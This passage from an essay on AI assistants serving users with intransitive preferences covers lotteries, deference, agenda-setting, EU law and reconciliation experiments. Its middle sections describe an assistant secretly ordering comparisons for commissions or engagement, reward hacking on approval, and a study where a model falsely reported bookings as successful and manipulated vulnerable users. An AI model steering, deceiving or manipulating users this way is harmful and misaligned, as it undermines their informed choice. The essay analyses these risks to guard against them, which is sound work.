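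But Fishburn's scores describe how strongly a person prefers one option to another, and choice frequencies don't measure that. If two flats were identical except that one was $1 cheaper, the renter would pick the cheaper one every time. The margin would be 0.5, the largest possible, although hardly anything is at stake. An assistant that used frequencies as strengths would give this preference more weight than the preference between X and Z, where the renter wavers over 16 minutes of commuting and $300 a month.

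The lottery can also change abruptly when one estimate changes slightly. If the renter picked X over Z 51% of the time, with the other frequencies unchanged, the lottery would give X 59%, Z 39% and Y 2%. At 49%, Z would beat both of the others and get 100%. An assistant can't estimate a frequency that precisely from a realistic number of choices. Even at the true figure of 60%, the renter would pick Z more often than X in about one in eight runs of 20 choices. An assistant relying on such a run would find no cycle and always book Z.

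The renter may still want to exchange the flat after the draw, even though the lottery protects them from regretting how the assistant chose it. Suppose the draw comes up X. The renter has no reason to ask for another draw, because the lottery and X are evenly matched. But if they ask for Y instead, they get a flat they choose over X 70% of the time.

This matters less for frequent, low-stakes decisions. Suppose a user's preferences among three restaurants have the same frequencies as the renter's among the flats. Over 30 dinners, the lottery would pick one restaurant about 15 times, another about 10 and the third about 5. No single restaurant would have done better on average, and an unwelcome draw would spoil only one evening. The assistant would still need to check that the preferences stay the same from one dinner to the next, since many people don't want to eat at the same place two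 nights running.

The renter would have to live with the result of a single random draw for the year of the lease. One time in six, the assistant would sign for Y, even though the renter prefers Z to Y in four comparisons out of five, and the only reason it could give is that the draw came out that way. Before choosing this way, the assistant should at least ask whether the renter is willing to have their home picked at random.

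## Following the user's choices as they stand

If the renter doesn't want the assistant to draw lots, the assistant can leave the decision to them. It would then be respecting the renter's choices, which could mean any of three things:

- carrying out each choice between two flats as the renter makes it
- showing the renter the full list once and booking whichever flat they pick
- acting on the renter's own view of whether their choices should be consistent

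### One renter, three results

Suppose the renter has reserved flat X and must sign a lease by Friday. Flat Y comes on the market on Tuesday and flat Z on Thursday. An assistant that carries out each choice switches the reservation to Y, then to Z, and the renter signs for Z.

An assistant that waits until Thursday and shows all three flats together may get a different answer. The 10-minute rule only compares two flats at a time, so the renter has to extend it to three. One natural way is to cross out any flat whose commute is more than 10 minutes longer than the shortest, then take the cheapest of the rest. That eliminates Z, and the renter signs for Y.

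The assistant could also tell the renter that their choices conflict and ask whether that bothers them. Suppose the renter says it does, because minutes add up and they were wrong to ignore eight of them. That standard favors the shortest commute, so the renter signs for X. A different renter might see nothing wrong with the cycle, and the assistant would then have to follow either their choices between pairs or their choice from the full list.

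### The freedom to be inconsistent

The simplest argument for deference is autonomy. The renter will commute and pay the rent, so the decision is theirs, and they don't owe the assistant consistent reasons for it.

The economist Robert Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, defends this freedom with a story about Joe, who can buy a lottery ticket for £11 and later sell it back for £9. The ticket has a one in 100 chance of winning £1,000. Joe prefers the ticket to £11 when he is unhappy, but prefers £9 to the ticket when he is happy. He can't predict his moods, so he may buy the ticket when he is unhappy and sell it when he is happy, which leaves him £2 poorer with no ticket.

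Sugden thinks Joe can reasonably want the freedom both to buy and to sell, provided he regards both moods as his own, even though it might seem that he would be better off with fewer options. The best arrangement according to his unhappy preferences would let him buy but not sell, while the best according to his happy ones would stop him from buying at all. Sugden shows that no weighted average of the two makes full freedom the best arrangement. But Joe bought when he wanted to buy and later sold when he wanted to sell. He values the opportunity to act on his preferences when he has them, however unstable they are.

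Sugden turns this into a rule for comparing sets of options. One set is at least as good as another if, for every option in the second, the first contains one that Joe would like at least as much in any mood. By this rule, the freedom to buy and sell is worth more to Joe than either restriction.

The rule assumes that Joe has a consistent ranking in each mood, so it gives contradictory results for the renter. Removing Z from the list leaves the renter no worse off, because X is still there and they prefer it to Z. Removing X as well leaves them no worse off, because they prefer Y to X. But Y alone is worse than the full list, because they prefer Z to Y. Sugden's formal rule therefore suits the adviser, who has a consistent ranking each day, better than the renter. His underlying idea, that people have an interest in being able to get what they want when they want it, doesn't depend on the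 rule.

Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, compares this interest to that of a 30-year-old choosing a pension. A larger pension is better than a smaller one, and the 30-year-old doesn't need to know yet whether they will spend the money on a world cruise or on dementia care. Similarly, an assistant can hold all three flats as long as that is free. But on Friday the renter must sign one lease, and the value of keeping options open doesn't help them choose which one.

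In the same reply, Sugden criticises economists who try to correct people's choices. He argues that they assume, without psychological evidence, that each person has an "inner rational agent" whose true, consistent preferences are distorted by error. In one experiment he discusses, people valued the same investment twice, once from its final payout and once from its rate of return. When people who misunderstood compound interest gave two different values, the researchers treated the one based on the payout as correct. Sugden replies that the two descriptions are like two languages, and neither is more correct than the other. One could say the same of the renter's direct comparison of X with Z and the two comparisons that go through Y.

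Sugden accepts that some choices are plain mistakes, such as picking a box of pears thinking it contains bananas. An assistant should likewise tell the renter if they have misread a rent.

Another economist, Christian Schubert, objected that people sometimes want to restrict their own future choices. Sugden, in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, agrees that some do, for example to resist addictive products, but considers such cases exceptional. He adds that a competitive market can't be relied on to help, because it will sell people both a constraint and a way out of it. A personal assistant could do better by holding a renter to an instruction such as "show me no more flats once I've chosen". Other critics, in *Taking psychology seriously*, call Sugden's criterion a step in the right direction but say it makes too little use of what psychologists know.

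### The self-torturer

Some philosophers think a cycle can be reasonable. The best-known example comes from Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. During a trial period he can try the various settings, and then the dial returns to 0. Each week after that, he may either leave the dial where it is or turn it up by one and receive $10,000. He may never turn it down.

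He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each week he would rather move up one setting and take the money. But settings far apart feel very different, and the highest are agonising. At 1,000 he would have $10 million and would gladly give it all back to return to 0. So he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Nobody has deceived him, and he knows from the trial period how the high settings feel. An assistant that carried out his choice each week would take him to 1,000.

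One reply compares the puzzle to the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. "Heap" is a vague word, and many philosophers conclude that removing a grain can't always leave a heap intact, even though nobody can identify the grain that makes the difference. "Too painful to be worth the money" is vague too, so some turn of the dial may fail to be an improvement even though no particular turn is clearly the bad one.

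Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore argued in 2006 that it is contradictory to suppose that no step ever perceptibly increases the man's pain. Two settings that feel the same side by side can still be told apart by comparing each with a third. He might be able to tell setting 40 from setting 60, but not setting 41 from setting 60. If each step adds some pain, we can add up the increases. If the pain at 1,000 is bad enough to outweigh $10 million, the average step adds pain that outweighs $10,000, so at least one step is a bad bargain.

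But this sum assumes that the cost of the whole equals the steps' total cost, which people with such cycles deny. The renter may value 16 minutes more than twice as much as 8. The appeal to vagueness also concerns whether each step really is better for the man. He would still choose to turn the dial each week, and if we define preference by choice, that is enough for a cycle.

Quinn accepted the cycle and recommended that, after the trial period, the man plan to stop at a reasonable point, say setting 15 with $150,000, and stick to the plan even though he would then prefer to go one further. Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice also apply here, since at 15 the man has the same reason to continue that he had at 14. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou points out that people judge options as good, acceptable or terrible as well as comparing them with each other. These judgements give the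 man a reason to stop well before the agonising settings, though not at any exact number.

The danger of following each of a user's choices therefore depends on how bad the options in the cycle can get. The renter would find any of the three flats acceptable, so at worst they end up in one they would have liked to exchange. The self-torturer's choices lead to agony, and his assistant would serve him much better by asking him once, after the trial period, where he wants to stop.

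### Can "better than" go in a circle?

Quinn's cycle is made of preferences, but Larry Temkin, in *A Continuum Argument for Intransitivity* (1996), and Stuart Rachels, in *Counterexamples to the Transitivity of Better Than* (1998), argue that "better than" can itself go in a circle. A typical version of the argument starts with two years of torture. A slightly milder pain that lasts twice as long seems worse, and a still milder pain that lasts twice as long as that seems worse again. After enough steps, the pain is no more intense than that of a hangnail but lasts for an enormous length of time. If "worse than" is transitive, the hangnail must be worse than the torture, yet almost anyone would choose the hangnail, however long it lasted.

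In Temkin's explanation, what matters can depend on which two things we are comparing. Length matters most when we compare two similar pains, but intensity matters most when we compare torture with a hangnail. The renter's 10-minute rule works the same way.

The main answer, which Broome has defended at length, is that transitivity is part of what comparative words mean. If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cat, then Ann is taller than Cat, and no measurement could show otherwise. If "better than" works the same way, at least one judgement in the series must be wrong. The judgements about very long pains are the most likely to be wrong. After 20 doublings the pain lasts about two million years, and nobody has reliable intuitions about that. Temkin's defenders can reply that we can't learn how much a long, mild pain matters from the meaning of a word.

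Sugden thinks transitivity may well be part of the concept of value, but not of the concept of preference. Whether a particular person's preferences are transitive is a question of fact, so the renter's cycle is real even if Broome is right. In that case, at least one of the three preferences doesn't match which flat is better, but the cycle doesn't show which one. If Temkin and Rachels are right, all three preferences could be correct, and an assistant that reversed one would introduce an error.

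### Is such a user impossible to align with?

Some work on AI alignment excludes people like the renter. Liu and colleagues assume that every individual has a strict ranking, because cyclic preferences "would make it impossible to align with a single individual, let alone a group".

That is true if aligning with someone means finding one reward function that agrees with all their preferences. But a model that compares options in pairs can fit a cycle. Liu and colleagues themselves remark that people are not perfectly rational in practice, and count this as another reason to use such a model.

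The claim also fails if aligning with someone means acting towards them in a certain way. Suppose the renter tells the assistant to show them every flat within their budget, book the one they pick, and never pay a fee to return to a flat they have already given up. The assistant can follow this instruction completely, and the renter can check that it did, even though no flat satisfies all three preferences.

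The assumption is more reasonable for the paper's main purpose of estimating how often a group's majority preferences form a cycle. If every member's preferences are consistent, the group's cycles can't come from cycles in the members' own preferences.

### What a good assistant would do

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose a target of this second kind. They argue that an AI assistant should follow the norms of its role and treat a user's preferences as evidence about how to help, rather than as something to maximise. On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows exactly what the user wants. When options are hard to compare, it helps the user make an informed choice instead of pretending to know which is better. It also looks for the values behind a request and considers other people's interests.

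Looking for the values behind the renter's preferences could help them a lot. If they care about the commute because they have to collect a child from nursery by six, knowing whether 28 minutes is short enough may settle more than any number of pairwise choices.

The paper's arguments about rationality support the renter less, because they justify gaps in preferences, not cycles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that rationality only requires preferences to be "coherently extendible", meaning that the gaps could be filled in to give a consistent ranking. The renter's preferences fail even this weaker test, because filling in gaps can't remove a cycle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept a single reward function for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. Choosing among three flats by rent and commute is a very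 narrow task, yet no single reward function fits the renter's preferences.

Norms also depend on whom the assistant works for. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) stress that suitable behaviour varies with role and context, and that people disagree about it. Customers might accept that a letting agency's assistant promotes the agency's flats, but the renter's own assistant shouldn't do so. Even for the renter's own assistant, the norms leave much undecided. One good human assistant would book what the renter asked for, while another would first mention that the renter had said the opposite on Tuesday. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the people affected should negotiate such standards.

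### When a forced answer looks like a cycle

Before following a user's cyclic preferences, an assistant should check that it didn't create the cycle by insisting on an answer. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a rational person who judges options by two standards and can't always weigh one against the other. When forced to choose, this person weighs the standards differently from one occasion to the next. Their choices sometimes reverse as a result, so an observer thinks they make mistakes.

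The result concerns reversals, but forced answers can also produce cycles. The traveller who can't choose between Barcelona and Lisbon still can't choose when the Lisbon trip becomes $10 cheaper, though they prefer the cheaper Lisbon trip to the full-price one. Suppose an assistant asks about all three pairs and won't accept "I can't say", so the traveller answers at random when Barcelona is involved. One time in four, they will pick Barcelona over the cheaper Lisbon trip and the full-price Lisbon trip over Barcelona. These answers form a cycle with their real preference for the cheaper Lisbon trip over the full-price one.

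Asking again won't expose the problem if the traveller remembers their first answers and repeats them. Letting the user say that they can't compare two options is easier. Benavoli and colleagues note that the usual methods of collecting preference data don't allow this answer.

Once the assistant knows about the gap, it can easily defer to the traveller. It can book Barcelona or the cheaper Lisbon trip, and only has to avoid the more expensive one.

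### Who decides what the user sees

The most serious objection to carrying out each pairwise choice is that, when preferences cycle, whoever orders the questions can decide the outcome. The renter may choose freely every time and still end up with the flat somebody else wanted them to have.

Sugden is fairly relaxed about outside influences on choice. He imagines that on a hot day he buys a chilled sweet drink he would have ignored on a lower shelf, and says he still values being able to buy it. But a shop has competitors, and Sugden (2004), in *The Opportunity Criterion*, showed that a market can satisfy his standard when traders compete to profit from inconsistent consumers. If one assistant controls every offer its user sees, no such competition protects the user.

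If the renter chooses once from the full list, nobody can influence the result through the order of the questions. The renter sees X, Y and Z together and rejects two of them knowing the alternatives. However, whoever writes the list can still influence the result. Suppose the renter takes the cheapest flat whose commute is within 10 minutes of the shortest, and there is also a flat V, with a 12-minute commute and a rent of $2,500.

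| Flats on the list | Within 10 minutes of the shortest commute | Renter's pick |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z | X and Y | Y |
| Y and Z | Y and Z | Z |
| V, X, Y and Z | V and X | X |

If the assistant leaves out X, which the renter wasn't going to pick, the renter switches from Y to Z. If it adds V, which they don't pick either, they switch from Y to X. The renter can limit the assistant's power over the choice by deciding in advance what goes on the list, such as every available flat under $1,800 within a given area. That works for three flats, but few people would read through a hundred, and any shortlist gives the assistant some of that power back.

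Having the renter choose once from the full list doesn't end the cycle either, because a renter who picked Y would still take Z if the assistant asked about those two alone. Suppose the agency emails the next morning to say Z is still available. The renter keeps Y if the assistant treats the first choice as final, but is back to making pairwise choices if it forwards the email. Before showing the list, the assistant can ask whether the renter would want their choice treated as final or would want to hear about later offers, since they don't yet have a particular flat to defend.

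## Profiting from a user's cycle

An assistant that controls which flats the renter compares, and in what order, can largely decide where the renter lives. It can also charge for each switch, and the renter will have agreed to every step either way.

The renter's own assistant could run the money pump in place of the letting agency. It would be better placed, because it knows which flat the renter holds and which one they would rather have. The charge could take the form of higher rent rather than a fee. The rent increases calculated earlier, almost $192 a month for one trip round the cycle, would add about $2,300 to a 12-month lease on the flat the renter started with.

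### Choosing the order

The assistant can also use the cycle without charging anything. It asks the renter to compare two flats, then to compare the winner with the third. The order of these comparisons is called the agenda, and there are three possible ones.

| First comparison | Renter picks | Flat held back | Renter signs for |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | Y | Z | Z |
| Y and Z | Z | X | X |
| X and Z | X | Y | Y |

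The flat held back from the first comparison always wins. Each flat loses to only one of the other two, and the winner of the first comparison has already beaten one of them, so it must lose to the flat held back. In a longer cycle, the assistant can start further back in the cycle and present the flats in order, so that each new flat beats the one before.

An assistant that wants the renter in Z therefore opens with X and Y. Everything it says about the flats can be true, and the renter sees all three and gets their choice in each comparison. But they never compare Z with X, which they prefer to Z. The order wouldn't matter for a user who always followed a consistent ranking, because their favourite would win whenever it came up. It also wouldn't matter if flat W were on the renter's list, since W beats each of the other three, so the assistant would have to leave W out to get the renter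 into Z.

The renter's choices vary, so the agenda doesn't settle the outcome completely. With the choice frequencies of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.60, it still has a large effect:

| Flat | Chance of being chosen if held back | Chance if in the first comparison |
|---|---|---|
| X | 54% | 18% |
| Y | 50% | 14% |
| Z | 68% | 32% |

Holding a flat back raises its chance of being chosen by 36 percentage points. Part of that gain doesn't depend on the cycle, because a flat held back has to win only one comparison instead of two. If the user chose at random, the gain would still be 25 points.

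### What the order is worth

Suppose Z's agency pays the assistant's developer $300 for each signed lease and the other agencies pay nothing. The developer can expect $204 from a renter like this one if the assistant holds Z back, and $96 if it doesn't. Sponsorship could work the same way. The last position is the valuable one here, although advertisers usually pay to appear at the top of a list. A renter who saw a "sponsored" label on Z would know that somebody paid, but not that the payment bought Z its place in the order.

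A service that earns money from its users' time has a different reason to exploit the cycle, which is to keep the search going. Whichever flat the renter holds, the assistant can truthfully report that one they like better is still available. Each message gives the renter a reason to come back without bringing them closer to a decision.

### How training could produce this

An assistant could learn to do this without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant each time the user approves a suggestion. An assistant that always suggests the next flat in the cycle would earn about 21 approvals in 30 suggestions and take the renter round about seven times, provided the renter doesn't lose patience. One that helps the renter settle on a flat and then stops would earn only one. Training would therefore favour leading the renter round the cycle, because that earns more reward.

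Training could produce order-setting in a less obvious way. If the renter always follows the 10-minute rule, every agenda ends with a flat they have just picked, so their approval doesn't favour one agenda over another. The choice of agenda then depends on whatever else is in the reward. Even a small bonus for revenue would lead the assistant to save the flat with the highest commission for last, and its approval ratings wouldn't fall.

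Experimental evidence indicates that training on approval can teach a model to manipulate people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it mentioned the error. After a few rounds of training, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

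In another setting, users discussed problems such as drug use with the model. When only 2% of them were easily influenced, the model learned to recognise those users from background details and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while treating everyone else properly. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to change what it had learned. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

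Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the results show the effect of training on exploitable feedback, not how often real users give it. None of the simulated users had cyclic preferences, either. But the renter can't see the comparison that the assistant leaves out, just as those users couldn't see the failed booking. And a filter for lies or dangerous advice wouldn't flag a conversation that compares X with Y and then Y with Z.

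A milder version of the problem affected the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. OpenAI later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Nobody seems to have run a corresponding experiment on users with cyclic preferences.

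### Sellers and their software

A dishonest seller could exploit the renter's cycle even if the renter's assistant is honest. If the assistant accepts any switch that fits the renter's stated preferences, an agency's software can run the money pump as fast as the two programs can exchange messages. At $10 a switch, a $100 spending limit would stop it only after ten switches, or three full trips around the cycle and one more step.

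An agency with a single flat can still choose when to offer it. In the earlier example, the renter held X, heard about Y on Tuesday and Z on Thursday, and signed for Z on Friday. Y's agency would have done better to wait until after Z's offer. The renter would have turned down Z because they preferred X to Z, then given up X for Y. If both agencies understood this, each would wait for the other to offer first.

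The assistant can remove the advantage of going last by collecting offers until a deadline and showing them to the renter together. It can also avoid telling agencies which flat the renter holds or how the renter chooses. An agency that doesn't know about the 10-minute rule can't tell which rival it should wait for.

### Does competition protect the user?

Some economists argue that competition protects people with unusual preferences. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson 2018) describes a shopper who thinks that eating an apple will save their life, and so values it at $10 million. The mistake costs them nothing, because competing sellers charge everyone the same price. But if the shopper thinks only one farm's apples will work, and the farmer knows this, the farmer can charge them much more.

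Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved in *Safety in Markets* that, in a competitive market, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with, even if their preferences change over time and they wrongly predict their own behaviour.

Laibson illustrates the result with a person who has three units to consume today, two tomorrow and one the day after. They always give later days half the weight of the current day, but wrongly expect that tomorrow they will weigh the last two days equally.

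| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| One trader, after the first trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| One trader, after the second trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| Competing traders, after the first trade | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Competing traders, after the second trade | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A single trader leaves this person with less on each day. When traders compete, they have to offer better prices, so the person can change their mind and end up where they began without losing anything. For the renter, competition would push the $10 fee down to whatever a switch costs the agency.

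The theorem doesn't cover the renter, however. It assumes that everyone makes their best choice and that preferences are time-separable, meaning that how much a person values consumption on one day doesn't depend on what they consume on another. People with such preferences may change their ranking from day to day, but they always have one. The renter has no ranking of the three flats, so none of them is the best choice. According to *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Gabrieli and Ghosal showed in 2013 that a competitive equilibrium can fail to exist when preferences over time are not transitive.

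Switching flats also takes time and paperwork. In an earlier version of the theorem, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that when trading is costly, exploitation is plausible only if people misjudge their own future behaviour. People like Tversky's students, who didn't realise that their preferences were intransitive, might well do so.

An honest assistant may not win customers from one that sets the order for profit. Laibson explains why, using the example of a bank that offers cheap accounts and makes its money from hidden fees. Customers who know about the fees avoid them and keep the cheap account, so they have no reason to move to an honest bank that charges the full cost openly. Similarly, commissions might pay for a free assistant. Users who understood that it set the order for profit could ask to see all the flats at once and go on using it for free. An honest rival that charged a subscription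 would struggle to attract them, and the other users wouldn't know why they needed it.

Even where the theorem applies, it only rules out ending up with strictly less. A renter steered from X to Z doesn't have strictly less, because they have a different flat at a different rent. Competition could therefore eliminate the switching fees without preventing steering through the order in which choices are offered.

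### Steering for the user's own good

If the assistant presents the flats in pairs, one pair has to come first. A developer might argue that the assistant may as well use the order that is best for the user, but it can instead draw the order at random, let the renter choose it, or show all three flats together. A random order wouldn't give the renter a better flat on average. It would only prevent anyone from choosing the flat for them.

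An assistant's claim to be acting for the user's good is also hard to check when the user's preferences form a cycle. Whichever flat the assistant steers the renter towards, it can point to another that the renter likes less. If one assistant favours X for its short commute and another favours X because it earns a commission, both would hold back the same flat and could give the same justification.

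If the assistant has a good reason to favour X, such as trains from Y and Z often running late, it can tell the renter, who can then weigh that against the rent. Setting the order secretly would only add influence that the renter can't question.

The argument for steering is stronger when some of the options are terrible, as they are for the self-torturer. But his assistant can protect him openly, by explaining where his weekly choices lead and asking him in advance where he wants to stop.

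Steering a single renter among three acceptable flats may well do little harm. But an assistant used by 100,000 people with this renter's preferences could move about 36,000 of them into Z by holding it back. Z's agency could then raise the rent or neglect repairs and still fill its flats.

### What EU law forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, including harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, set out four conditions for that ban, all of which must hold:

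- Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques materially distort people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

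Any assistant on sale in the EU meets the first condition. Order-setting could meet the second even if everything the assistant says is true. One example of a subliminal technique in the Commission's guidelines is misdirection, which means drawing attention to some content to keep people from noticing other content. The ban doesn't require human intent. The guidelines mention systems that learn to manipulate because manipulation can "game" training on human feedback. They exempt incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

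The third condition is harder to apply. According to the guidelines, an informed decision requires knowing the available options and, where relevant, how the AI system may affect one's behaviour. The renter knows about all three flats but not that the order determines which one they choose. But it isn't clear which decision they would "otherwise" have made, because each order leads to a different flat and none of the three is the natural baseline.

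Order-setting will usually fail the fourth condition, because ending up with a flat the renter finds acceptable is unlikely to count as significant harm. The Commission considers how severe, lasting and widespread the harm is and how vulnerable the people affected are. Repeated swaps that add $2,300 to a year's rent would make a stronger case for significant harm, particularly if they affected many people. Recital 29 of the Act, which explains the ban, says harm can build up over time. It also says common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves manipulative.

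A second ban in Article 5 covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that it applies only to vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Having cyclic preferences is therefore not enough for the ban to apply.

The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices may be a better fit. It covers practices that are likely to lead consumers to buy something they otherwise wouldn't. Under the Commission's guidelines, even presenting accurate information can breach the directive if the presentation distorts the decision. But the directive's usual test is a practice's effect on an average consumer, who probably doesn't have cyclic preferences. The AI Act lets authorities consider the effect on a specific person when manipulation is personalised, but it requires significant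 harm. An assistant that steers a small number of users with cyclic preferences between acceptable flats could fall outside both laws.

Breaking the Article 5 bans can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, and about a year after the bans took effect in February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that no authority had announced any enforcement. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) said the enforcement rules would start to apply on 2 August 2026. The report concluded that Article 5 already covers the most harmful "dark patterns", designs that push users into choices, and promised to monitor the rest. A new ban took effect on 2 December 2026, but according to EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI 'nudification'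 apps comes into force* (2026), it covers sexual images made without consent.

### Developers' own rules

Developers can set stricter rules for their models than the law does. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and lists selective emphasis and hiding relevant facts as forms of steering. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models rules out influencing people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. It also treats influence that the model wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong.

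On a broad reading, both documents forbid an assistant to hold Z back for a commission. They are less clear about an assistant that learned to do this in training and has no aim of its own to hide. A more specific rule would cover both cases by saying that the assistant must not order comparisons to influence the result unless it tells the user. If the assistant told the renter that it had held Z back and that they hadn't yet compared Z with X, the renter could ask for that comparison before signing.

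## Asking the user to resolve the cycle

Suppose the renter does ask to compare Z with X before signing, and picks X. The assistant now has all three choices in the cycle. It can show them to the renter together and ask whether they want to change some, all or none of them. Economists who study how people revise their choices call this reconciliation.

The assistant can ask without first knowing whether the cycle is real. If one choice was a slip, the renter can correct it, and if they meant all three, they can say so. Confirming the cycle by repetition would take about 1,200 choices, while asking takes a few minutes. But asking only helps if people can say something useful about their conflicting choices when they see them.

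### An experiment on second thoughts

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested this on 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They count a choice as a mistake if it breaks a rule and the person would not stand by it after realizing that it does.

In the first stage, the subjects looked at 18 rules for choosing between lotteries, which could pay from $0 to $30 and were represented by coloured circles. For each rule, they decided whether to have it determine their choices or to choose for themselves. Under the transitivity rule, someone who picked black over grey and grey over white would automatically get black rather than white.

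Six of the rules were standard principles of decision theory, six were their opposites, and six were meaningless. Anyone who wanted the opposite of transitivity was asking for a cycle, since that rule would give the same person white rather than black. Nielsen and Rehbeck included these absurd rules to see how many people would accept any rule at all, whether to please the experimenter or to save effort.

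In the second stage, the subjects made 33 choices between lotteries, many adapted from experiments in which people had broken the standard rules. In the third, they saw each conflict between a rule they had wanted and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing.

Each subject received a $7 fee for taking part, plus earnings from one decision drawn at random from the whole experiment, which could be an original decision or a revised one. If the draw landed on a rule the subject had accepted, they got the lottery that the rule selected. Subjects therefore had a financial reason to accept only rules they agreed with and to revise only choices they no longer liked. On average, they received about $14 in total.

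83% of subjects wanted transitivity to make choices for them, and 11% wanted its opposite. But 43% of those who wanted transitivity then broke it. Across all six standard rules, people who had wanted a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't (30% against 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance). An assistant therefore can't assume that a user who values consistency will choose consistently.

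The subjects who wanted transitivity broke it 41 times. They changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 66% of these cases and dropped the rule in 5%. They left the conflict alone in 17%, and in the other 12% they changed something but were still inconsistent. When their choices conflicted with the opposite rule, they gave up the rule much more often, in 11 of 22 cases.

### Slips and cycles with reasons

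These figures may not mean that two users in three will resolve a cycle if an assistant points it out. Nielsen and Rehbeck report in their online appendix that only nine of the 41 conflicts were cycles among three lotteries. The other 32 came from a list of six questions, each a choice between the same lottery (a 75% chance of $25, otherwise $5) and a sure amount from $14 to $16.50.

Someone who takes $14.50 over the lottery but prefers the lottery to $15 has a cycle, assuming they would rather have $15 than $14.50. There is no obvious reason to choose this way, so it was probably a slip. The subjects corrected it in 22 of the 32 cases and dropped the rule in none. In the nine cycles among three lotteries, they changed their choices five times, dropped the rule twice and did nothing twice.

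Even those nine may tell us little about the renter. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) points out that one lottery in each set was plainly attractive, so a cycle there probably came from inattention. In one set, for example, the best lottery paid $11.60 on average and the others about $8. None of the three flats stands out like that, and the renter has a reason for each choice.

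Bayle and colleagues also reanalysed the original data, giving each person equal weight however many conflicts they had. They found that people revised their choices to fit the standard rule more often than to fit its opposite for two rules, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. They found no reliable difference for the other four. But the comparison for transitivity is uneven, because Nielsen and Rehbeck never asked about the opposite rule on the list of sure amounts, where people made most of their corrections.

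Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that someone who picks an option from a longer list also picks it from a shorter one that still includes it. The renter breaks this rule too if they pick Y from the full list of flats but Z when they see only Y and Z. Bayle and colleagues tested the rule in a new online experiment with 451 people. On average, those who had wanted the rule and broken it revised 21% of their violations to fit it, compared with 7% for the opposite rule, which is absurd. The difference was statistically significant, but both rates were low, and 51% of participants had accepted the absurd rule.

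Bayle and colleagues didn't retest transitivity, because too few people choose its opposite to allow a comparison. Nielsen and Rehbeck collected more cases in another version of their experiment, which charged people $1 for making a choice themselves instead of following a rule. Those who wanted transitivity broke it 40 times and changed their choices to fit it in 30 of these cases, but 35 of the 40 cases came from the list of sure amounts. Bayle and colleagues also cite experiments from the 1960s and 1970s which suggested that people want to correct intransitive choices, though these used small samples and weak or no incentives.

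### When people stand by their choices

A German experiment found almost the reverse. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, used lotteries from earlier research on regret, in which each choice in a cycle can have a reason behind it. One set consisted of:

- a 40% chance of €24, otherwise €5
- a 70% chance of €14, otherwise €3
- €9 for certain

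With the right pairing of outcomes, someone who hates to miss a large prize may prefer the second lottery to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third.

In one part of the experiment, 112 people saw these lotteries in the same plain format that Nielsen and Rehbeck used. Those who had wanted transitivity broke it 42 times, and they never changed their choices to fit it.

| What people did about the conflict | Nielsen and Rehbeck, all 41 | Nielsen and Rehbeck, nine cycles of three lotteries | Herweg and colleagues, 42 |
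|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 66% | 5 | 0% |
| Dropped the rule | 5% | 2 | 31% |
| Left the conflict alone | 17% | 2 | 64% |
| Changed something, still inconsistent | 12% | 0 | 5% |

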